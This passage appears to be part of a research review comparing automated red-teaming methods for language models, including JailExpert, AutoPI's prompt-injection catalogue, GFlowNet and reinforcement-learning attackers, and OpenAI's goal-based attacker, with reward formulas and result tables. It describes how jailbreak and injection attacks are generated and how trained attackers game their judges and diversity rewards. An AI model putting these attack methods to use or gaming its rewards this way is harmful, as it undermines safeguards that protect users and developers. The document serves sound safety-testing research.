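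The system picks a common and often successful pattern to represent each group. Given a new request, it applies every group's pattern, ranks the results by how well they match the center of their group, and tries them in that order. When one fails, it next tries a past attack from the same group with a similar meaning and a good success rate. It then updates the counts.

JailExpert uses variety to find a successful attack, not as a goal in itself. Its groups keep it from repeatedly trying patterns of the same type, but once an attack works, looking for a second weakness would not serve its purpose.

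On 110 new requests and seven target models, JailExpert's average success rate was 90%, compared with 73% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the other methods. It also needed few queries per request, about 3.5 for Llama 2 7B and 7 for GPT-4, judging by the efficiency scores Wang and colleagues report (success rate divided by number of queries).

But JailExpert had a head start, because Wang and colleagues built its initial record of attacks by running the four methods against the target models. They then tested it with new requests but apparently on the same models, and the efficiency measure seems to leave out the queries used to build the record.

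Success counts can also become outdated. Suppose a pattern has 900 successes and 100 failures when the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. Even if the pattern fails every time after that, its recorded success rate will only fall to 50% after 800 more failures. A system that ranked patterns by this rate alone would waste many attempts. JailExpert wastes fewer because it moves on after a failure, but a rate based only on recent attempts would adjust faster.

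### Searching a catalogue of techniques

*AutoPI*, from November 2026, makes coverage an explicit goal of prompt-injection testing. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and meant to make the agent do what the attacker wants. AutoPI uses PIATLAS, a catalogue that divides these attacks into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

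For each test scenario, the attacker model writes one injection for every sub-technique, guided by the sub-technique's definition and an example. If none of them works, AutoPI has the attacker rewrite the failed injections using the same sub-techniques. The prompt for these rewrites includes the attacker's recent failures, so that it doesn't repeat them, and a judge's explanation of what went wrong. FLIRT, by contrast, shows its attacker model only successful attacks.

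AutoPI doesn't carry successful attacks from one scenario to the next. It uses its catalogue instead of a growing collection, and selects techniques in a fixed order rather than by past scores. Testers can add new techniques by updating the catalogue.

A second version of AutoPI starts from one human-written injection and keeps revising it, without using the catalogue. The paper compares both versions with PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before the test, and with CtH, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The target was the open model Qwen3.6-35B, in 949 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark.

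| Attacker | Scenarios with a successful attack | Techniques that succeeded, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, one revised seed | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 |

The success rates are for attackers using roughly equal compute, while the technique counts for PIMiner and CtH come from longer runs. The catalogue version had the lowest success rate and the widest coverage. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios, but more than 99% of its successes used the same technique.

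Part of the catalogue version's lead comes from using the same catalogue to write attacks and to measure their variety. The gap is smaller when 98 successes from each attacker are compared. AutoPI then averages 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. Embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the catalogue, gives a less clear result. Over all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another. AutoPI led with both models on the scenarios that the benchmark's own injection couldn't break.

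The order of the catalogue also affects the count, because AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario and so tries techniques late in the catalogue less often. This probably makes its coverage look lower than it would if every scenario ran to the end.

As with FLIRT, the results of the version with one revised seed depend heavily on the human starting point. The seed was written for AgentDojo and worked without revision in 10.4% of that benchmark's scenarios. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, the same seed worked in none of the 41 scenarios. Revising it raised that to 12, compared with 14 for the catalogue version in the same number of attempts. That difference is too small to show which version is better, but the seed no longer gave the large advantage it had on AgentDojo.

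Robust targets yield far fewer successful attacks to compare. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the catalogue version of AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios using nine techniques, while CtH broke 5 using seven.

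## A same-target comparison with trained attackers

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared example prompting with reinforcement learning on a chatbot that had no safety training. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on models that had learned to refuse.

Lee and colleagues compared six attackers, all versions of GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. The example-prompted attacker was GPT-2 with no extra training. It was given five harmful requests, drawn at random from two public datasets, and wrote another. The supervised attacker was GPT-2 fine-tuned on 3,003 requests from the same datasets. The other four started from this supervised attacker and continued training on feedback from the target. One used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and another used PPO, a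 more elaborate one, with an extra reward for novelty. The last two were GFlowNets, one with a second training stage and one without.

### A reward for new attacks

The novelty reward comes from Hong and colleagues. To stop the attacker from repeating itself, they compare each new prompt with all the prompts it has written since training began, and subtract points for similarity. Leaving out the penalties for drifting from the initial model and for writing gibberish, the reward is

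$$r(x) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\text{Self-BLEU}(x) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\text{Sim}(x) \;-\; \lambda_3 \log \pi(x)$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the judge's score for the target's answer, Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording with earlier prompts, and Sim is the cosine similarity to those prompts. The last term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker is unlikely to write. Hong and colleagues set the first two weights to 1 and the third to 0.01.

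Suppose only the similarity term is active. Attack A scores 0.9 with the judge and has an average similarity of 0.2 to earlier prompts, so its reward is 0.7. After the attacker has written it hundreds of times, the average similarity might be 0.8, which reduces the reward to 0.1. Attack B, which scores 0.6 and has a similarity of 0.2, now has a higher reward of 0.4. FLIRT's diversity objective considers only the current list, so it doesn't penalize an attack for resembling earlier prompts outside that list.

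Hong and colleagues tested this attacker against plain reinforcement learning, zero-shot prompting and a version of stochastic few-shot generation. On two instruction-following models with little safety training, it drew toxic answers more often than any of them, and its successful prompts were more varied. On Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, each method wrote 120,000 prompts. The novelty-reward attacker found about 50,000 distinct prompts whose answers scored above 0.9, compared with the roughly 500 that Hong and colleagues reported for the baselines. The baseline results varied widely, however, and plain reinforcement learning found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in four runs against GPT-3.5.

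The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew answers classified as toxic from Llama 2-chat 7B, a model with heavy safety training. But the published examples are mostly harmless or confused questions about things like pets and parents. The model typically replied, politely and wrongly, that the question made no sense, and the classifier gave some of these replies scores above 0.9. Sixteen people wrote 100 prompts between them to provoke the same model, and no reply scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of how much automated red teaming can find. It could equally mean that the attacker had found the classifier's mistakes, which people trying to provoke real toxicity would have no reason to look for.

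### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

*Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. If the only possible outputs are prompts A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 3 and 6, then *Z* is 10, and a perfectly trained attacker writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. An attacker that maximizes its average reward writes only C.

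Lee and colleagues train the attacker by minimizing

$$L(x) = \bigl(\log Z + \log p(x) - \log R(x)\bigr)^2$$

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so training estimates *Z* as it goes. Suppose the estimate is correct, at 10, and the attacker writes B 60% of the time. *Z* times *p*(B) is then 6, twice B's reward, so training makes B less likely even though B works.

The reward has two parts:

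$$R(x) = r(x)^{1/\beta}\; p_0(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first part depends on the judge's score, which Lee and colleagues average over five answers on a log scale. The second part is the probability that the starting model would write the prompt, which discourages gibberish. With their setting of *β* = 0.1, the attacker should write a prompt that scores 0.9 about 357 times as often as an equally natural one that scores 0.5. But it should write one that scores 0.999 less than three times as often as one that scores 0.9, so training gives it little incentive to concentrate on the very best prompts.

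This is close to the target distribution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Lee and colleagues note that for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning. The practical difference is probably in how they search for attacks. About half of the GFlowNet's training prompts come from a store of earlier ones, so the attacker can keep learning from a rare success long after finding it.

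The second part of the reward, which measures naturalness, can strongly favor short prompts over longer ones that also work well. Lee and colleagues give three examples of effective prompts, one short and two longer. The short one was more than 10²⁴ times likelier under the starting model than either of the others, so its reward was higher by about the same factor. The weight on naturalness also matters, because the attacker exploits the judge's errors with strange text if the weight is too low and writes natural prompts that don't work if it is too high.

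The second stage largely avoids this trade-off. Lee and colleagues keep every prompt from the first stage that passes cutoffs for both the judge's score and naturalness. They then go back to the supervised attacker and fine-tune it on these prompts, weighting them equally, so that a successful prompt the first-stage attacker would rarely generate again counts as much as any other.

### Results on Gemma

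The main test used Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and Llama Guard judged the answers. The success rates are averages over five runs. Lee and colleagues measured the training times in a separate test, with Llama 2-chat 7B as the target.

| Attacker | Success on Gemma | Success on ten other models | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompting | 18.31% | 7.7–27.3% | None |
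| Supervised | 3.94% | 0.2–6.3% | Not reported |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one | 5.3 days |
| PPO with novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 4.3 days |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.57% | 4.5–43.6% | 1.7 days |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16% | 22.9–77.2% | 1.8 days |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate, but it generated almost the same prompt every time. The two-stage GFlowNet was nearly as successful, and in tests on several targets it was the only attacker with both a high success rate and varied prompts.

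Only two of the five trained attackers beat example prompting on Gemma. The first-stage GFlowNet did worse than untrained GPT-2 with five examples in its prompt on Gemma and on nine of the ten other models. An appendix to the paper gives different Gemma rates for two attackers, 26.71% for example prompting and 14.99% for the supervised attacker. With those figures, the supervised attacker moves ahead of the first-stage GFlowNet, but example prompting still comes third.

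A plausible explanation for the novelty reward's zero is that when a target refuses nearly everything, the judge's score stays close to zero whatever the attacker writes, so the attacker can easily raise only the novelty part of its reward. A similar test on Llama 2-chat 7B fits this explanation, since the novelty-reward attacker's prompts were very varied, with a mean cosine distance of 0.85, but none of them worked. Hong and colleagues had warned that the novelty weights may need tuning for each model or task. A successful attack on Gemma was possible, however, because REINFORCE found one.

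### Why one prompt transfers badly

REINFORCE's prompt failed completely on nine of the ten other models and succeeded 90.8% of the time on Mistral 7B. An attacker that repeats one prompt will rarely get a rate in between, because the prompt either works on a model or doesn't. A varied set of attacks is likely to include some prompts that work, so variety can improve the transfer rate without making any individual prompt more transferable.

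The two-stage GFlowNet succeeded 2.5 to 4.4 times as often as example prompting on each of the ten models. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from a GFlowNet trained against Llama 2-chat 7B also worked on GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with other attackers for that test.

Nothing in the example-prompted attacker's prompt had been selected for working on Gemma, so the attacker was no more adapted to Gemma than to the other models, and "transfer" doesn't really describe its results. This is also why its success rates on half of the other models could be higher than on Gemma.

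A trained attacker can adapt to a new target without repeating all of its training. Lee and colleagues tested the prompts stored during the first stage on the new model, kept the ones that worked, and repeated only the second stage, which had taken about two hours in the Llama 2 test. This substantially raised the success rate on all five models they tried. The stored prompts are much like the attack collections in Rainbow Teaming and JailExpert, except that they serve as training data instead of exemplars or parents.

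### Safety training on each method's attacks

Lee and colleagues also paired each attacker's 1,024 prompts with refusals, fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each set, and attacked each copy with every method. The table shows how often three of the attackers then succeeded.

| Gemma trained on attacks from | Example prompting | REINFORCE | Two-stage GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks (original model) | 18.3% | 98.5% | 85.2% |
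| Supervised attacker | 18.5% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Example prompting | 15.2% | 0% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | 17.2% | 0% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 17.7% | 0% | 88.1% |
| Two-stage GFlowNet | 1.7% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma became much safer against varied attacks only when it was trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's attacks. Training on any of the five sets stopped REINFORCE's prompt, so a tester who had measured only that attack would have concluded that all five sets worked perfectly.

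Variety alone wasn't enough either, since training on the varied example-prompted attacks lowered that attacker's own success rate only from 18.3% to 15.2%. More than 800 of the 1,024 prompts had failed to get unsafe answers from the original model, so most of the training set showed Gemma how to refuse requests it already handled safely. A better test of example prompting would keep generating prompts until it had as many successful ones as the GFlowNet, then train on those.

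The table leaves out the copy trained on the novelty-reward attacker's prompts because the published figures for it are unreliable. For both GFlowNets, the copy's rates and the variation between runs match the original model's to two decimal places. The figures for example prompting and the supervised attacker also appear to be swapped.

The drop to 3.8% may overstate how safe the model became. Lee and colleagues didn't train a new GFlowNet against the safer model, and the Rainbow Teaming experiments showed that new attacks can succeed far more often than old ones.

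### A floor for example prompting

The comparison is weak evidence of how well a system like FLIRT would do. GPT-2 is a weak model even compared with the other attackers in this literature, its exemplars were random, and it got no feedback. Stochastic few-shot generation and FLIRT both use the target's answers to choose exemplars. The 18.31% is best read as a lower bound on what example prompting can achieve.

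The trained attackers received far more feedback from the target. The published settings imply that the GFlowNet generated about 320,000 new prompts during its first stage and received five answers to each, or 1.6 million answers. The example-prompted attacker received none before the test. An experiment could easily narrow this gap by giving the example-prompted attacker examples from the successful prompts that the GFlowNet had collected. This would show how much of the GFlowNet's advantage comes from having good examples and how much from changing the attacker's weights.

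*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison that includes both example prompting and Rainbow Teaming. The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and each method again produced 1,024 attacks. The paper groups successful attacks with similar embeddings and counts the groups, so reworded copies of one attack count only once.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
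|---|---|---|
| Example prompting | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

A developer looking for different weaknesses would have learned more from example prompting than from PPO. Example prompting failed 97% of the time, but its about 26 successes included 21 distinct attacks, while PPO's about 940 successes included only three.

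Stable-GFlowNet, Kwon and colleagues' own method, was far ahead of both. It avoids estimating *Z* by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$L(x_1,x_2) = \left(\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever *Z* is. The method also skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to prompts that contain very unlikely strings of text. The rule against unlikely text had the largest effect, raising the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67 when it replaced the usual naturalness term in an ordinary GFlowNet. Switching to pairwise comparison then raised the number to 108.

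Example prompting came much closer to Stable-GFlowNet on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a model that none of the attackers had trained against. It found 78 distinct attacks, compared with 90 for Stable-GFlowNet and six for the ordinary GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet's count varied by about 24 between runs, so its lead over example prompting may not be real.

### Rankings that change with the set-up

The novelty-reward attacker did best in Hong and colleagues' tests, failed completely against Gemma, and had a 37% success rate in Kwon and colleagues' comparison. Differences in code may explain some of this variation. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) put five reinforcement-learning attackers into a shared program because small differences in implementation had made published results hard to compare. They found that larger batches made training more stable. The novelty-reward attacker did about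 as well without the KL penalty, but much worse when they also dropped LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. They used only GPT-2 as the attacker and target, so the best settings may differ for larger models.

The two-stage GFlowNet method also worked on a newer target. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) used it to attack Gemma 3 4B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the attacker. The success rate was 8% after supervised training alone and 79% after both GFlowNet stages, and the prompts also became less similar to each other. Training with Llama Guard as the judge, instead of Qwen's safety classifier, made the attacks more successful but less varied in Turkish, and less successful but more varied in English.

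*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran several trained attackers as baselines on Llama 3.2 1B, including the two-stage GFlowNet, the novelty-reward attacker and CALM, which rewards novelty in individual words instead of whole prompts. It didn't include example prompting. For each prompt, it takes the most toxic of several answers, as scored by Perspective API, and it reports the average of these scores instead of a success rate.

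By this measure, CALM beat the GFlowNet on the original target. The order was different under another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, and on two other targets, for which Lee and Lee didn't retrain the attackers:

| Target | Measure | CALM | Two-stage GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Perspective API | **0.610** | 0.568 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Detoxify | 0.415 | **0.613** |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Human ratings of harm | **0.517** | 0.467 |
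| Qwen3 4B | Perspective API | 0.373 | **0.405** |
| Mistral 7B | Perspective API | 0.319 | **0.543** |

The human ratings cover only 20 answers per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful, so the small gap in those ratings could easily be due to chance.

ToxiPrompt, Lee and Lee's own attacker, came first on all five measures, though on Mistral its lead over the GFlowNet was only 0.003. It first trains for novelty alone and then for toxicity. At test time, it generates several candidates and keeps the one that draws the most toxic answer, provided the prompt is novel enough. This selection step may account for part of its lead on toxicity.

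Its diversity scores are also hard to interpret. ToxiPrompt had a Self-BLEU of 0.03, compared with 0.23 for CALM and 0.43 for the GFlowNet. But the prompts Lee and Lee publish as their most successful examples contain strings of swear words in several languages, mixed with fragments of computer code. Random strings rarely share word sequences, so they count as very diverse under Self-BLEU. Perspective API gives high scores to answers that repeat the swearing, but polite instructions for committing fraud could score close to zero. Llama Guard, which Lee, Kim and colleagues used on Gemma, is designed to flag such instructions. The same attacker could therefore do well in one of these studies and badly in the other.

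## OpenAI's combination of example prompting and reinforcement learning

The studies described so far mostly compare example prompting with reinforcement learning. In late 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two. They started from the familiar trade-off that prompting gives varied attacks that rarely work, while reinforcement learning gives attacks that work but are nearly all the same. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the research, describes this trade-off as a typical weakness of automated red teaming.

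OpenAI's system first prompts a model to write a long list of goals, which have to be varied but don't have to work as attacks. It then uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve those goals.

### Goals and grading questions

A goal is one specific thing the attacker should get the target to do. In a harmless example from the paper, the goal is to persuade the user to exercise every day. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question for grading the target's answer, which in this example is whether the text urges daily exercise.

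For prompt-injection tests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the goals after seeing a few examples. For jailbreaks, a language model took questions that human red teamers had written for an Anthropic dataset and converted them into goals and grading questions. The original questions cover many kinds of harm but almost never work on GPT-4 Turbo without changes.

The attacker's prompt contains the goal and one example attack, which is often little more than a plain request. Unlike FLIRT's exemplars, this example only shows the attacker what to ask for, so the attacker must learn during training how to make the attack succeed.

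A language model scores each attack by reading the target's answer and the grading question, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the reward. In the jailbreak tests, Beutel and colleagues averaged this probability with a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for unsafe text.

A second reward keeps the attack close to its example. If *s* is the cosine similarity between their embeddings, the reward is

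$$R_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.75)}}$$

A similarity of 0.95 gives a closeness reward of 0.88, and a similarity of 0.55 gives only 0.12. Because the examples differ, an attacker that stays close to each one can't write the same attack for every goal. The closeness reward appears to matter more for diversity than the grading questions do. With the grading questions alone, the jailbreak attacker did about as badly on diversity as plain reinforcement learning. Adding the closeness reward raised diversity significantly, although Beutel and colleagues trained each version only once.

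### Several attempts at the same goal

Even with varied goals, the attacker tended to reuse a few tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore gave it five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, they used an automatic message to tell the attacker whether the attack had worked, warn it if the attack was too similar to earlier ones, and ask for something different. Earlier attempts stayed in the prompt, including failures, which FLIRT leaves out.

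From the second attempt onwards, the attacker earns a diversity reward based on its most similar earlier attempt:

$$r_T = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{Sim}(x_t, x_T)$$

Suppose the third attack has a similarity of 0.3 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Its diversity is one minus the higher similarity, or 0.1. Using the average similarity would give a diversity of 0.4, so using the maximum penalizes near-copies much more.

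Training then compares this number with the rest of the batch. If *μ* is the batch's mean diversity and *σ* its standard deviation, the final reward is

$$R_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(r_T-\mu)/(\sigma + 0.1)}}$$

With a mean diversity of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack with a diversity of 0.4 scores 0.92, and one with 0.2 scores 0.08. Because scores are relative to the attacker's current output, an attack of average diversity always scores 0.5, even when the whole batch is repetitive.

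The diversity reward also compares each attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal, and there are at most four of these in training. This short history has an advantage, since Zhao and colleagues warn that rewarding distance from past attacks leads to stagnation as the history grows. But the reward doesn't stop an attacker from using the same five tricks for every goal.

Having the history in the prompt wasn't enough to produce variety. Beutel and colleagues also gave ten attempts to attackers that had not trained on sequences, and their attacks didn't become more varied from one attempt to the next, despite requests for something different. However, the test put the untrained attacker at a disadvantage because it ran at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness. In most of the published examples, its tenth attempt was identical to its first.

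The rewards don't encourage planning, because each attempt earns only its own reward and the attacker gets no credit for an early probe that makes a later attack succeed. One test of *GPT-Red* (2026), a later OpenAI attacker, also involves carrying lessons forward.

### Removing the topic from the comparison

When each attack has a different goal, the embeddings of two attacks can again be far apart because their topics differ, even if their tactics are the same. Beutel and colleagues want to compare style, meaning an attack's tactics and manner, so they remove the part of each embedding that encodes the goal.

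They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans them. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and *φ*(*x*) as the embedding of attack *x*, the style part is

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x)\,QQ^{\top}$$

The subtraction removes everything that lies in the directions of the batch's goals. In this invented case, the first two numbers of each embedding encode the topic and the last two encode the style:

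| Attack | Topic part | Style part |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| C | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |

A and B use the same tactic on different topics, while A and C use different tactics on the same topic. On the full embeddings, A is 0.9 from B and 0.1 from C. On the style parts, A is 0 from B and 1 from C, so the example with the same tactic is closer, as a tester would want. JailExpert's semantic drift has a similar purpose, but it subtracts the embedding of a single request.

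Real embeddings don't separate topic from style this cleanly. The example attacks also have a style, so removing their directions probably removes some style too. An attack on a topic outside the batch's goals causes the opposite error, because the subtraction leaves in the new topic, which then counts as a new style.

### Multiplying the rewards

The attacker's total reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

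The closeness reward applies only to the first attempt and the diversity reward only to later ones. Where a factor doesn't apply, Beutel and colleagues replace it with a constant.

The length factor exists because the attacker learned to raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text. Models do this outside red teaming too. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on maths problems learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers scaled diversity credit by the answer's similarity to the question, the model switched to random text superficially related to the question.

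FLIRT adds its objectives together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In a product, nothing can make up for a factor near zero:

| Attack | Success | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.95 | **0.97** | 0.02 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | **0.20** |

The sum favors A, which almost never works. FLIRT partly avoids this problem because only successful attacks can enter its list, but an attacker trained with a summed reward has no such safeguard, as the novelty-reward attacker's failure on Gemma suggests.

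Multiplying the factors also makes weights unnecessary, because doubling one factor doubles every attack's reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. A tester can still make one factor matter less by narrowing its range. Beutel and colleagues keep the length factor between 0.5 and 1, so length can reduce an attack's reward by at most half.

The drawback is that an attacker with almost no successes learns little from the other factors. If success is 0.01, raising diversity from 0.2 to 0.8 adds only 0.006 to the reward. Beutel and colleagues found that factors too close to zero hurt training.

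The direct evidence for multiplying rewards rather than adding them is modest and comes from outside red teaming. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a chat model both ways, using rewards for quality and diversity. Multiplying them won 55.2% of comparisons on one benchmark and adding them won 53.2%. The two methods did about equally well on the other benchmarks.

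Adding a diversity reward to the success reward can work in red teaming, but not reliably. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, researchers at NVIDIA gave the two equal weight. In one set-up, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on unfamiliar goals, but in another, training collapsed. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers suspect that better settings might have prevented the collapse.

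GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, raise an objection to multiplying. A product can have a sensible optimum and still rank imperfect attackers badly. Suppose prompts A and B always work and C never does, and an attack's diversity is its average distance from the attacker's other output, with copies at distance 0 and different prompts at distance 1:

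| Attacker writes | Success rate | Average of success × diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| A 50%, C 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

The best attacker ranks first, as it should. But the attacker that fails half the time and has found only one working prompt ranks above the one that never fails and has found two. This is because C, though useless itself, makes each copy of A look less repetitive. The diversity measure that Beutel and colleagues use is less open to this problem because it looks at the most similar earlier attempt, so a second copy of A still has an exact match in the history, regardless of what came between.

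A third option is a threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a response diversity credit only if its quality passes a set level. For red teaming, this would stop failed attacks from earning credit for novelty, but an attack just below the cutoff would lose all its diversity credit because of a tiny difference in the judge's score.

### Results on jailbreaks

Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo with models about the size of GPT-3.5. These attackers had no safety training, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks. Each attacker had ten attempts at each of 654 new goals. An attack counted as successful if the Moderation API gave GPT-4 Turbo's answer a score of at least 0.5. Figures after ± show the variation between three training runs.

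| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity (novelty reward) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Goals and closeness reward, single attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Multi-step, ordinary diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step, style diversity reward (full method) | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

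The paper calls its diversity measure cosine similarity, but higher figures mean more varied attacks, so the numbers are presumably distances.

The full method raised the prompted attacker's success rate from 1% to 79% while keeping more than half of its overall diversity and about 70% of its style diversity. As expected, rewarding differences in style instead of overall differences increased style diversity and slightly reduced overall diversity. Success also fell from 86% to 79%, but the drop is well within the variation between runs.

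These diversity figures appear to cover all attacks, including failed ones, so the prompted attacker's score of 0.24 describes a set in which 99% of attacks failed. The diversity of the successful attacks alone would be more useful to a developer, but Beutel and colleagues don't report it.

The curiosity baseline is hard to judge because its success rate varied widely between runs. Two runs at 93% and one at 21%, for example, would produce the figures in the table. The baseline also measured novelty against only the last ten batches, so an old attack could count as new again. Hong and colleagues' attacker measured it against the whole of training.

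### Successful attacks on the wrong goal

The success rates in the table count any unsafe answer, even if it is unrelated to the assigned goal. When scored by the grading questions, the multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time, the single-step attacker 15%, the curiosity-based attacker 1%, and plain reinforcement learning 0%.

The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the Moderation API and ignore the goal. The reward allowed this because, although its main factors were multiplied, the success factor was itself an average of two scores. Two invented attacks show the effect:

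| Attack | Moderation score | Goal score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | **0.49** | 0.02 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.18** |

The average is higher for A, which no longer pursues its goal. Beutel and colleagues mention that they could have multiplied the two scores instead, but they report no test of this. Multiplying them might have kept the attacker on its goal, or it might have left the attacker too few early successes to learn from.

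The multi-step attackers may have followed their goals less often than the single-step one because only their first attempt earned a reward for staying close to the example. Later attempts earned a reward for being different, and changing the subject is an easy way to be different. In the published examples, the tenth attempt was often about an unrelated topic.

The goals were meant to determine what the attacker asked for, but in this test they seldom did more than give each attack a different starting point. A developer testing whether the target would help with one particular crime would therefore learn little from an attack that got help with a different one.

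### Results on prompt injection

In the prompt-injection tests, the hidden instructions were mostly harmless, such as to add a link or answer in a particular style. The attacker trained on web pages and then attacked the results of function calls, the data that other software returns to the model.

No general classifier can grade this task, because adding a link may be right for one user and wrong for another. Beutel and colleagues therefore had only the grading questions to measure success, and they couldn't run plain reinforcement learning or the curiosity baseline.

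| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Single attempt in training | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Multi-step, ordinary diversity reward | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Full method | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting, with nearly the same overall diversity. Although the success rate is lower than in the jailbreak result, this is better evidence for dividing the work, because an attack counted only if it achieved its assigned goal. The case for multi-step training is weaker here because, averaged over ten attempts, the full method's lead over the single-step attacker in both style diversity and success is within the variation between runs.

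OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company has since used reinforcement learning to find and fix prompt injection weaknesses in a released browser agent before attackers exploit them.

### Variety that readers couldn't see

Beutel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks, and their impressions didn't always match the scores. They found the curiosity baseline's attacks fairly uniform despite its diversity score, and saw that their own single-step attacker relied on a small set of tactics. They report no human ratings, so it is unclear how much the full method's higher style score reflects differences a reader would notice.

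*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that any reward based on wording or embedding distance has this weakness, because an attacker can rephrase a sentence or insert unrelated text while keeping the same strategy. It instead breaks successful attacks into reusable components and rewards a new success when the known components can't explain it.

Beutel and colleagues also warn that the attacker may exploit the judge's errors, though they saw anecdotal signs that narrow grading questions make this less common. But in the jailbreak tests, the attacker mostly optimized for the general Moderation score, and the same classifier determined which attacks had succeeded. The researchers also found the method sensitive to small changes in the reward, so another team might not get the same balance of success and variety.

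### The prompting baseline

Beutel and colleagues cite FLIRT but didn't run it. Their prompted attacker had only one example, which hadn't been chosen for its success. It also started afresh with every goal, so it couldn't use an attack that worked on one goal as an example for the next, whereas FLIRT could. The success rates of 1% and 2% are therefore weak evidence of what example prompting can do once it has working attacks to imitate.

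Better instructions can make a large difference even without any training. In the NVIDIA study, a large model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request, and a list of grading questions. The attacker's prompt combined a goal with one example and one disguise. With these prompts, an untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded 34% of the time on the goals used for training, and reinforcement learning raised that to 85%. On goals the attacker hadn't trained on, where separate detectors scored the attacks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate much less, from 21% to 29%.

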